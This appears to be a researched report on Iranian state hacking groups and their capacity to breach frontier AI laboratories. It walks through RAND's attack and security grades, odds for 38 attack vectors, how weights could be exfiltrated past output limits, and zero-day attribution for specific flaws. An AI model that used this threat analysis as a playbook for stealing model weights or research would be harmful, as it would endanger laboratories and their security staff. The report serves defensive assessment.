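# Technical sophistication of Iranian state hackers against hardened targets, including frontier AI laboratories

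## Iran's state hackers and the question to be judged

Iranian state hackers break into computer networks for the Islamic Republic, and most of them work for one of two security services. Over nearly two decades they have spied on dissidents and foreign ministries, destroyed companies' data and tampered with the controllers that run water systems. Many of their victims had weak defences, so there is less evidence of how they fare against a hardened target, meaning an organisation with prompt patching, phishing-resistant login, separated networks and active monitoring. A frontier laboratory, a company that trains AI models at or near the best current capability, has strong reasons to adopt such defences. Its most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

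### Who runs the hacking

The two services are the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS). *Beyond Hacktivism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, places the IRGC, a military force, directly under the supreme leader and the MOIS under the civilian presidency. The presidency's control may be nominal, since Anderson and Sadjadpour concluded in *Iran's Cyber Threat* (2018) that it did not control the country's cyber capabilities, and pointed to cases of one part of the Iranian government hacking another. Private contractors also do some of the hacking. In August 2026 the United States charged 17 members of one Iranian company, the Mabna Institute, over intrusions at 144 American universities and at least 53 firms, according to Infobae's *Sin alto el fuego en el ciberespacio* (2026).

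Iran's state hacking system developed piecemeal. Anderson and Sadjadpour found little sign of state-aligned hacking before 2007. The hackers' first large task was to watch and silence the opposition after the mass protests of 2009 began. The American-Israeli sabotage of the Natanz enrichment plant, which destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges, gave Tehran a reason to develop a way to retaliate. The operators came from local universities and hacking communities, and their ability varied too widely for a single skill level to describe them all.

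One early case resembles the problem an AI laboratory faces. An Iranian hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and forged certificates that let Tehran spy on Gmail users inside Iran. Breaking into this weaker but trusted company made it unnecessary to break into Google.

### The groups and their names

Eight names recur in the evidence. The aliases and usual work in the table come mainly from *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026* (Fokker and Fernández Provecho, 2026), a survey by the security company Trellix, as do most of the sponsors. The sponsors listed for APT34 and APT35 are CSIS's attributions, and MuddyWater's comes from *MuddyWater* (2018), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour.

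| Group | Also called | Sponsor | Usual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT34 | OilRig, Helix Kitten, Hazel Sandstorm | MOIS | Espionage against governments, telecoms and energy firms in the Middle East |
| MuddyWater | Seedworm, Static Kitten, Mango Sandstorm | MOIS | Espionage against governments, telecoms, finance and infrastructure, mostly by phishing |
| APT35 | Charming Kitten, Mint Sandstorm, Educated Manticore | IRGC | Phishing of academics, journalists and technology professionals |
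| APT42 | No separate alias in the Trellix survey | IRGC | Long personal approaches to officials and defence staff, then theft of their logins |
| Lemon Sandstorm | Pioneer Kitten, Fox Kitten, Parisite | Iranian state, service not named | Entry through remote-access systems, long stays in energy and infrastructure networks, some ransomware |
| UNC1549 | Overlaps with Tortoiseshell | IRGC | False job offers to staff in aerospace, defence and telecoms |
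| UNC1860 | ShroudedSnooper, Scarred Manticore | MOIS | Quiet, lasting access to telecoms and government networks |
| CyberAv3ngers | Bauxite, GreenJuliett, Hydro Kitten | IRGC | Tampering with industrial controllers, and publicity for it |

The UNC1549 row is the least certain. Fokker and Fernández Provecho have no entry under that name. They describe the activity under Tortoiseshell, drawing partly on a Google analysis of UNC1549. The two names therefore cover some of the same intrusions, but this doesn't establish that they refer to the same team. The last column also makes the division of labour look clearer than it is. Homeland Justice, a MOIS-affiliated group once known for destructive attacks on Albania, turned in 2025 to espionage through the email system of Oman's foreign ministry. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026)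 reports American sanctions on other MOIS-linked hackers over intrusions into infrastructure.

Iranian hacking groups have many names because nobody assigns official ones. Each security company sees the intrusions at its own customers, groups those that share tools, servers or habits, and names the groups by its own scheme. CrowdStrike calls Iranian groups Kittens and Microsoft calls them Sandstorms. Google's Mandiant uses numbers, with APT (advanced persistent threat) for groups it considers established and UNC (uncategorised) for clusters it has not yet placed. Because the companies start from different evidence, they group intrusions differently, and they sometimes revise their groupings. MITRE ATT&CK's *OilRig* (2017) records that the catalogue first tracked APT34 and OilRig as two groups and merged them when further reports showed the overlap. Malpedia's *CHRYSENE* still lists APT34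 together with Greenbug, while Malpedia's *OilRig*, another entry in the same online catalogue, lists APT34 without Greenbug.

Some names refer to public personas rather than teams of hackers. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* judges it highly likely that CyberAv3ngers is a persona operated by a state group. According to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026), the research company DomainTools goes further and distinguishes Intelligence Group 13, the IRGC unit that carries out the intrusions, from the persona that advertises the results.

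Iranian groups pass access to each other. According to MITRE ATT&CK, MuddyWater has mapped victims' networks, then shared what it learned with other Iranian hackers or sold it to them. Asking whether any one group could rob a laboratory alone is therefore not enough, since a group that is good at getting in might hand over to one that is good at staying in. But it would also be a mistake to add up every group's best performance and assume that Iran has one team with all of those skills, because such a team may not exist.

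### An intrusion from first access to copied data

Suppose a group wants an engineering company's design files. It can send an employee a deceptive message that leads to a false login page or a malicious file. This is phishing, and Fokker and Fernández Provecho found that it was the most common way recent Iranian intrusions began. The group can also attack an edge device, which is a VPN gateway, firewall or similar appliance between the company's network and the internet, but this usually requires a software flaw. If the attackers exploit the flaw before a patch is publicly available, it is a zero-day. If the flaw is already public and the company has not applied the patch, it is a known flaw, or n-day. Obtaining a zero-day takes far more effort or money, because somebody has to discover it or buy it, while using a known flaw mainly requires attacking before the company applies the patch.

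If an engineer opens the file, it installs a backdoor, a program that contacts a server the attackers control and waits for instructions. The backdoor restarts whenever the laptop does. The attackers search the laptop, collect the passwords stored by the browser and operating system, and use them to log in to other machines. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. Iranian groups do much of this with the administrative tools that come with Windows, because familiar programs attract less attention than new ones. Security researchers call using these built-in tools living off the land.

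The company may have segmented its network, so that access to one part does not give access to another. Segmentation should stall many intrusions. If the engineer's password opens the email server but not the design server, the attackers must find an account or a machine with access to both. If they do, they pack the files into an archive and copy them out of the network, which is called exfiltration, often over the same channel that carries the backdoor's instructions. Throughout the intrusion, the attackers also try to hide their tools, infrastructure and identity, which is called operational security.

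Each defence of a hardened target addresses one of these steps. Prompt patching closes known flaws, which leaves attackers to find zero-days. Phishing-resistant login ties the account to a physical key or device, so a fake login page collects nothing attackers can reuse. Monitoring gives defenders a chance to notice that an engineer's account is being used to read files the engineer never needed. None of these defences is enough alone. For example, an attacker who takes over a machine after its owner has logged in can bypass even phishing-resistant login.

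### The war since February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). A ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June and talks in September had not produced a settlement by the start of December. Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) describes a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz and an American blockade of Iranian ports, and Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that the memorandum has collapsed. Hacking has continued throughout. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress in November that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had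 targeted American infrastructure since the conflict began, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Infobae reports that the head of Israel's cyber directorate counted about 4,800 incidents in June 2026, up from 1,600 a year earlier. These figures count crude and skilled attempts equally, so they measure activity rather than sophistication.

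### Three meanings of sophistication

Technical skill, effect on the victim and willingness to take risks are separate things, and Iranian attacks have repeatedly shown a lot of one without much of another. Reports on Iranian hacking often call an attack sophisticated when they mean that it was very damaging or brazen.

On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders attacked French food shops by changing the settings of refrigeration systems at about 700 sites. Some units went from −27 °C to more than 50 °C, and at least 15 fires followed, according to Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*, a Greek newspaper's digest of French and American reporting. France formally blamed the IRGC on 9 November. The effects were severe, but the attack is much less impressive as a display of skill because the controllers were, according to The Hacker News, poorly secured.

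The 2023 campaign that made CyberAv3ngers known had the same pattern at a smaller scale. According to CSIS, the group compromised at least 75 Israeli-made industrial controllers, 34 of them in the American water sector. CISA's *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory from the American cyber defence agency and its partners, reports that the group could get in because the devices were on the open internet with their default passwords. It adds that the group had falsely claimed to have compromised several organisations in Israel, so the group's announcements are poor evidence even of what its attacks achieved.

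The group has since gained some skill. The security company Palo Alto Networks followed it from February 2025 to August 2026 and saw it expand from one manufacturer's controllers to those of several, The Hacker News reports. At one American victim, according to IOActive (2026), intruders altered a controller's program so that safety shutdowns and alarms no longer worked. That is not trivial, because it takes knowledge of industrial equipment. But the intruders still got in through a device that anyone could reach from the internet, so a laboratory with no such device exposed can learn little about its own risk from this attack.

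UNC1860 is far better evidence than the freezers of whether Iranian operators could cross a guarded network unnoticed. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe backdoors that send nothing out and wait to be contacted, and a component of Iranian antivirus software that the group rebuilt to run in the Windows kernel. The group's work caused no physical damage, and few people outside the profession have heard of it.

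Iran's hackers have changed most visibly in their willingness to take risks. In 2018 Anderson and Sadjadpour could still describe Iran's disruptive attacks as restrained and tit-for-tat. The Axios article *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, now sees a shift in both the hackers' capabilities and their readiness to use them. An executive at Claroty, an industrial security company, said in the same article that they had taken the gloves off. The change both men describe is real, though readiness is easier to observe than capability. An attacker who no longer fears retaliation will try to break into more targets, and may wipe or publish the data it finds. That makes an attempt on an AI laboratory more likely. It does not help much with stealing model weights, because an intruder whom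 the defenders notice halfway through leaves with nothing or with part of a file.

### The question in two parts

Whether Iranian hackers could "get into" a frontier laboratory is two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether they could compromise the laboratory's staff and peripheral systems, such as email, office software, suppliers, public websites and developer tools. For this they need only one person to make a mistake or one supplier to be careless, and they can choose among hundreds. The second is whether they could steal the model weights, which are kept in a separate and better-guarded part of the network. They would have to get there from their first foothold, stay long enough to find the files, and move a very large amount of data out without the security staff noticing. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers and defences on matching five-step scales,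 which can be used to describe more exactly what this second task requires.

The evidence on both questions is indirect. The targets that Fokker and Fernández Provecho list for these groups run from ministries and telecoms companies to Israeli technology professionals, with no frontier laboratory among them. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that Iran's foreign operations had mostly hit soft targets, and success against those proves little. And published cases are by definition the ones that somebody discovered, which probably makes Iranian operators look clumsier than they are. With those reservations, four tests can draw on the record:

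- Exploits. Do Iranian groups bring their own zero-days to edge devices, or do they depend on known flaws that a well-run organisation has already patched?
- Access through people. Can their phishing and false identities defeat phishing-resistant login, or find a way around it?
- Work after entry. Have they crossed segmentation in networks that somebody was actively watching, and how much did they manage to take out?
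- Secrecy. How long do they stay before anyone finds them, and how often do their own mistakes give them away?

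## What stealing a frontier laboratory's model weights would require

The four tests need a threshold, because hackers skilled enough to steal from a telecoms company may still be far from able to steal a laboratory's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most detailed public attempt to set one. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from frontier laboratories, and uses two scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, grades the resources and skill behind a single attack operation. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, grades defences, and each level should stop attacks at the matching OC level.

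Weights attract this much attention because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and a cost of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief would still need suitable computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the stolen files might reveal.

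### Five grades of attack operation

| Grade | Title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
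| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access with far fewer resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
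| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, with infrastructure and access from decades of work |

Each row gives the upper limit of a grade, so OC3 covers operations roughly comparable to the ten professionals in the table, or weaker. The titles are only examples of who might fall into a grade, and the definition prevails where the two disagree.

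The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the budgets suggest. An OC3 team of ten people working for six months puts in five person-years, while an OC4 team puts in 100. OC4's $10 million budget comes to $100,000 per person-year, much of which would go on wages in a rich country. Much of an OC4 operation's advantage must therefore come from things its budget does not cover, such as servers and tools from earlier operations and the legal powers of a state. RAND similarly points out that a state pays little to reuse a capability it has already built. The dollar figures are also a poor guide to Iran's capability, because wages there are much lower. The number of people, their range of skills and the time they can give to one target are better evidence.

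The scale grades operations, and a country can run operations of several grades in the same week. RAND puts even capable hacker groups in OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low priority. It estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. Assessing Iran therefore means asking which grade its best operations have reached, and whether it could mount another of that grade against a laboratory. The CyberAv3ngers campaign against controllers with default passwords needed no more than OC1 or OC2 skill, whoever ran it, and is almost no evidence of what the IRGC could do with 100 people and a year. An excellent backdoor, such as those of UNC1860, does not show that its owners can run an OC4 operation, which also draws on spies and people who can enter buildings.

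RAND names no country in its definitions or feasibility scores. Its discussion of state hacking gives figures for the United States, China and North Korea, and mentions Iran as a victim, because its nuclear programme was sabotaged. OC4 includes "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", but RAND doesn't specify whether Iran's are among them. Where Iranian operations fall on the scale therefore has to be inferred from the incident record.

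### Thirty-eight routes and their odds

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, mostly through software flaws
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a badly protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by training another on its answers
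- reaching data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps
- physical entry
- suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts estimated how likely each grade of operation was to succeed with each vector. These are the estimates that bear most on the Iranian record:

| Vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws with a patch available | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
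| Individual zero-days | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Deceiving staff | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Credentials left exposed | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Widening access after entry | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
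| Suppliers who hold the victim's information | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Bribing an insider | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These numbers are less alarming than they look. They apply to an average technology company with SL1 defences. When a vector is meant to defeat a particular defence, the company is assumed to have that defence too. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attackers one step closer to the weights. The figure of over 80% for deceiving staff is therefore not an estimate of the chance of phishing a laboratory that has issued everyone with hardware keys, let alone of stealing the weights.

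An attack on a laboratory would have to succeed at several steps in a row. With three steps, each with an independent 70% chance, it would succeed about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Repeated attempts and alternative routes raise the odds, because attackers who fail with one supplier can try another. Each of RAND's estimates also includes the attackers' willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. A government at war may accept risks that the interviewed experts did not have in mind.

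The estimates are rough. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and each published score is a rounded central value of their opinions. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, so the scores are least reliable for state operations. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND warned that several, including the one for deceiving staff, could change very quickly.

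Even so, the table shows which evidence can distinguish a state's work from a criminal gang's. Phishing cannot, because a lone OC2 professional has a good chance of fooling somebody at an ordinary company. Moving through an ordinary company's network after entry cannot either. A single zero-day is also not enough, because a well-funded gang could get one. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so an OC3 budget could cover a cheap one. At the top price, four would use up an entire OC4 budget.

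Defenders who expect an attacker to have two zero-days can rely on several layers of protection and on monitoring software, but an attacker with 50 can break one layer after another and attack the monitoring software too. Evidence that an Iranian group used several zero-days together, or replaced each one soon after its discovery, would therefore count for much more than evidence that it once had one.

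The other capabilities that RAND reserves for states mostly have little to do with hacking. A count of the published scores shows that nine of the 38 attack vectors get the lowest score for all attackers up to OC3 and a higher score for at least one of the two grades above (the report's text gives eight). They include planting a job candidate, evading physical access controls, breaking in with weapons, and picking up signals that leak from hardware. The published record of Iranian hacking provides little evidence about most of these. Iran might be better at them than its malware suggests, or it might be unable to use them in San Francisco.

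### From a staff laptop to the files

Model weights cannot stay in locked storage, because computers must load them to train or run the model. RAND distinguishes five settings where they need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the research systems where staff study and adapt it, the servers for the company's own use, the servers behind the public service, and the machines of customers who run the model on their own premises. Storage and backups add more copies. An attacker needs only one complete copy, so the least protected setting matters most.

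| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a chosen target | Weights on servers only, hardware keys for sensitive access, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, automated detection of unusual activity, two independent security layers |
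| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | A completely isolated network except for production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of those below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. A hardened target would be at about SL2 or SL3. Breaching one would be impressive, but it would not establish that an Iranian group could breach a system at SL4.

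Suppose attackers control a researcher's laptop at a laboratory that meets SL3 and has added parts of SL4. The laptop holds no weights. The researcher logs in to the systems that do with a hardware key, and the attackers may be able to wait for that login and use the open session. But the session only gives access to an interface that lets the researcher query the model or train it further, without reading the weight files. RAND argues that most work with weights needs no more than this. Wider access requires a colleague's approval, so the attackers must deceive or compromise a second person, or find a flaw in the interface or the system that checks approvals. Every unusual request also gives the monitoring staff another chance to notice the attackers.

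The experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict because fewer people would need direct access to the files.

If the attackers reach a server that holds the weights, the size of the files helps the defenders. Frontier weights run to terabytes. An unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, but a server that answers questions in text needs far less capacity. If the machines holding one copy of the model produce 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, they have to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. If the hardware limits them to that rate, sending out a terabyte takes about 290 days, even if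 the attackers use the entire allowance.

That arithmetic is only illustrative, and the time shrinks if the attackers control more machines. With 100 such copies, each leaking a different hundredth of the files, it falls to about three days. The laboratory also needs a fast route for moving newly trained models from the training cluster to the public servers, and attackers will look for it. RAND reports that the experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work. The calculation suggests that the speed of a theft depends heavily on how far an intruder can spread before anyone notices, which is one reason lateral movement matters so much in the Iranian record.

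Even when a file is encrypted on disk, a processor normally needs the decrypted version in memory, where an intruder with enough control of the server can read it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory and releases the key only to approved software on hardware whose identity has been verified. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it still judged the technology too immature for production use.

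Even if all of these controls are sound, the weights can leak through something they don't cover, such as a forgotten copy on a research server or an emergency account that can unlock everything, which companies sometimes give to engineers or legal staff. The break-in at LastPass, a password-storage company, began on an employee's personal computer. The attackers needed no zero-day, because they got in through a flaw in a media program for which a patch had been available for more than two years. They then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the password to open sensitive company material.

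According to RAND, SL5 was out of reach in 2024 for any organisation working without government help and new equipment. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that existing, proven technologies are enough to build special data centres for running finished models. These would have strictly separated systems, one-way data links, limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and trials, so the proposal does not describe how the public versions of frontier models run today.

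The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. SL4 is therefore a reasonable working standard for protection against a state, but nobody has shown that it works.

### What the laboratories promise

No company has to meet these levels, which RAND offers as guidance and not as a standard. The laboratories make their own commitments. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a preparedness framework that December. Such documents tie stricter safeguards to more capable models, and often define a tier by the attackers the company intends to keep out. In 2024, however, RAND found that they did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures.

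These commitments are voluntary, and Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, doubted that they were enough, because the companies compete with each other and their approaches differ. They studied seven American schemes for enforcing security rules, in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four ways of governing AI security. They expected self-regulation with some government help to achieve the least security. They gave a high rating only to legally enforced standards with inspections and government penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. These ratings are judgements about designs that nobody had tried on AI companies, but they do point to a gap in voluntary commitments, which give nobody the authority to check compliance.

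A laboratory's claims about its own controls are unverified until an outsider has tried to get past them, and some outside checks establish much more than others. RAND requires external reviews at SL2. At SL3 it adds an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the design and code and is told to test what a malicious insider could do. At SL4 the testers should have experience with intelligence agencies, and there should be repeated automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. A report that such a team tried to take the weights and failed would be good evidence that a laboratory could withstand a state, while even an accurate certificate for its general office security would be poor evidence.

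Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that most frontier developers might already be using the measures at the bottom of the scale, which closely follow ordinary good practice. Outsiders do not know for certain, so any estimate of Iran's chances has to assume a security level for the laboratory, and should be repeated for other levels.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

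Algorithmic insights are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to prepare training data. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Insights are harder to contain because they are spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and many staff need them to do their jobs. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for months would not stop an insight that fits in a paragraph. Participants in the study's workshop said that even a discovery as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

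The study lists 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights, including leaks by former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and former employees. These routes depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

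A laboratory's peripheral systems can therefore hold valuable secrets. An Iranian group that reads a researcher's email and shared documents may take the results of years of work without ever coming near the weights. Stolen weights would give Iran a working model at once, but a stolen training method would be useful only if it had enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without these could sell the method or pass it to somebody better equipped. Iranian groups already share and sell access to victims' networks, but selling a foreign government another country's AI research would be a different kind of trade, so the existing sales are weak evidence that it would happen.

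The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person access only to the part of the work they need. At the lower levels this is a small burden. Level 4 includes travel restrictions and rooms shielded against eavesdropping, and level 5 adds living quarters on site. Experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that some of the physical measures were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. Because researchers need to talk to each other, a laboratory may reasonably decide to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Attackers who reached only its email could then still find the methods behind its next model.

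## Exploit skill: zero-days and known flaws in edge devices

A group's exploits are evidence of how capable it is only if they are new. RAND's experts thought that even a lone professional had good odds of succeeding with known flaws, but that attacks drawing on a supply of many zero-days were much more likely to work for a state than for a criminal gang. The test for Iranian groups is therefore whether they find or buy new flaws or wait for others to publish them.

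Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. A VPN gateway, for example, has to accept connections from the internet because staff log in through it from home, and machines inside the network usually trust it. Most of these devices don't run the software that monitors laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour, so an intruder who controls one may go unnoticed for a long time.

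The flaws are often simple. Charrier and colleagues found that many arose because software failed to check its input or verify that a user had permission. Exploiting such a flaw can be much easier than corrupting a program's memory, which is how many attacks on browsers work. Breaking into a firewall is therefore impressive only when the attacker uses a flaw that nobody else has found.

### Google's count for 2025

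Google tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and attributed 42 of them. The figures below combine its review with two press accounts, The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* and Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. They include both firm and likely attributions.

| Attackers | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
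| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 |
| Chinese espionage groups | at least 10 |
| Espionage groups of all other states | about 5 |
| Criminals seeking money | 9 |
| Unattributed | 48 |

The text of Google's review names no Iranian group. Since The Record mentions Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the states responsible, at most three of the five remaining state cases could be Iranian, and possibly none are. Criminals used nine zero-days. FIN11, a criminal group, and its associates have used zero-days in four of the last five years, so a well-organised gang can use them repeatedly, which Iran's security services have not visibly done.

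A single year's count is weak evidence of a country's ability. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, though North Korean hackers presumably could still find them. Chinese groups used 12 in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025, so their count also varied but stayed well above zero. Iran was not among the leading states in 2024 either. The Record named China, Russia and North Korea in its report on Google's review of that year.

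The 48 unattributed cases could include some Iranian zero-days, but not many. The estimates here assume that none of the 42 attributed cases was Iranian and that Google's attributions were a random draw from the 90. If Iran had used one zero-day, there would be a 53% chance that it was among the unattributed cases. The chance that all of Iran's zero-days were unattributed falls to 28% if it used two and about 4% if it used five. One or two could therefore easily be among the unattributed cases, but ten, the Chinese figure, almost certainly could not.

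Attributed attacks are not a random sample, because investigators can more easily identify a group whose tools they already know than one that uses an exploit once against a single ministry. The total also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Google thinks its count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low because these devices are so hard to monitor, and an Iranian group targeting a government network might well choose such a device. The calculation is good evidence that Iran is not a heavy user of zero-days, but weak evidence that it has none.

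Later discoveries could change the count for 2025, probably by a little. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) first put Google's total for 2023 at 97. The total was 98 a year later, according to SecurityBrief UK, and is 100 in the latest review.

Surveillance vendors sell ready-made tools for breaking into phones and browsers, and Clement Lecigne, a security engineer at Google, told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks sell primarily to nation states. If Iran bought such a tool, its attacks might appear in the vendors' row and not under Iran. However, a tool for phones would do little against a VPN gateway.

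### Checking a zero-day label

Several reports credit Iranian groups with zero-days. Assessing such a claim requires three dates: when the group first used the flaw, when the flaw became public, and when the patch came out. Zero-days are usually defined by the patch date, but the date the flaw became public matters more for judging skill. If the manufacturer is slow to fix a public flaw, attackers can copy somebody else's exploit and still meet the definition.

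It also matters which attackers used a flaw before it was patched. One group may exploit it in secret for months, and after the patch a dozen others may use it against organisations that haven't installed the update. A report that calls the flaw a zero-day and then lists everyone who used it makes the later groups look as if they had discovered it.

The clearest example is Lemon Sandstorm, which Fokker and Fernández Provecho say targeted energy and infrastructure in the Middle East between May 2023 and February 2025. When its first access was disrupted, they write, the group turned to zero-days in industrial time-management software. Vulners' *PT-2025-18917* (2025) connects flaws in ZKTeco BioTime, which records staff attendance, with Iranian intrusions into the region's critical infrastructure, so BioTime was almost certainly the product.

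The group probably used a known flaw in BioTime rather than a zero-day, perhaps with an exploit that somebody else had written. Public entries for the BioTime flaws appeared on 3 August 2023, and an exploit was public from 1 April 2024. The campaign lasted 21 months, and the group could have used the flaws before they were public only in the first three. It is unlikely to have used them that early, because it turned to BioTime as a fallback after defenders had interfered with its original access.

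Fokker and Fernández Provecho also write that APT34 used zero-days in its operations from September 2024. In their entry on the group, they identify only one flaw, CVE-2024-30088 (its number in a public catalogue of software flaws), which APT34 used against governments in the Gulf. They give rough dates for the operations but no date for the patch, so their account does not establish that APT34 used the flaw before it was patched.

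Even an early use of CVE-2024-30088 by APT34 would be limited evidence of skill against hardened targets. The flaw allows privilege escalation, which lets attackers who already have access to a machine take fuller control of it, but it would not have got APT34 through a guarded perimeter.

An exploit for SonicWall remote-access appliances, which Google collected in late 2025, is a good illustration of the difference. It worked in three steps:

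1. It bypassed the login, through a flaw that SonicWall had patched in January 2025. Attackers who already had a valid session could skip this step.
2. It ran commands on the appliance, through a flaw that SonicWall had patched in March 2024 without announcing it.
3. It took full control, through a zero-day that SonicWall patched in December 2025.

The March 2024 patch would have stopped this exploit at its second step, even though the third step used a zero-day. Charrier and colleagues note that attackers could have reached the zero-day another way, such as through a newly discovered flaw, but the researchers had seen it used only in this combination. Prompt patching can therefore defeat an attack that includes a zero-day if the attackers still need a known flaw to reach it.

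The remaining claim concerns MuddyWater and CVE-2026-1281, a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM), which companies use to manage employees' phones. The security company Rapid7 links the flaw to MuddyWater and says attackers have used it as a zero-day. Those attackers may not have included MuddyWater, so the two statements don't establish that the group ever had a zero-day.

Ivanti disclosed the flaw on 29 January 2026. According to Telekom Security's *Mass exploitation of CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340 in Ivanti EPMM*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security believes that exploitation may have begun by summer 2025 and that other attackers joined shortly after the disclosure. The early attackers remain unnamed. Telekom Security declined to attribute the intrusions it investigated because by then so many groups and botnets had attacked the same systems.

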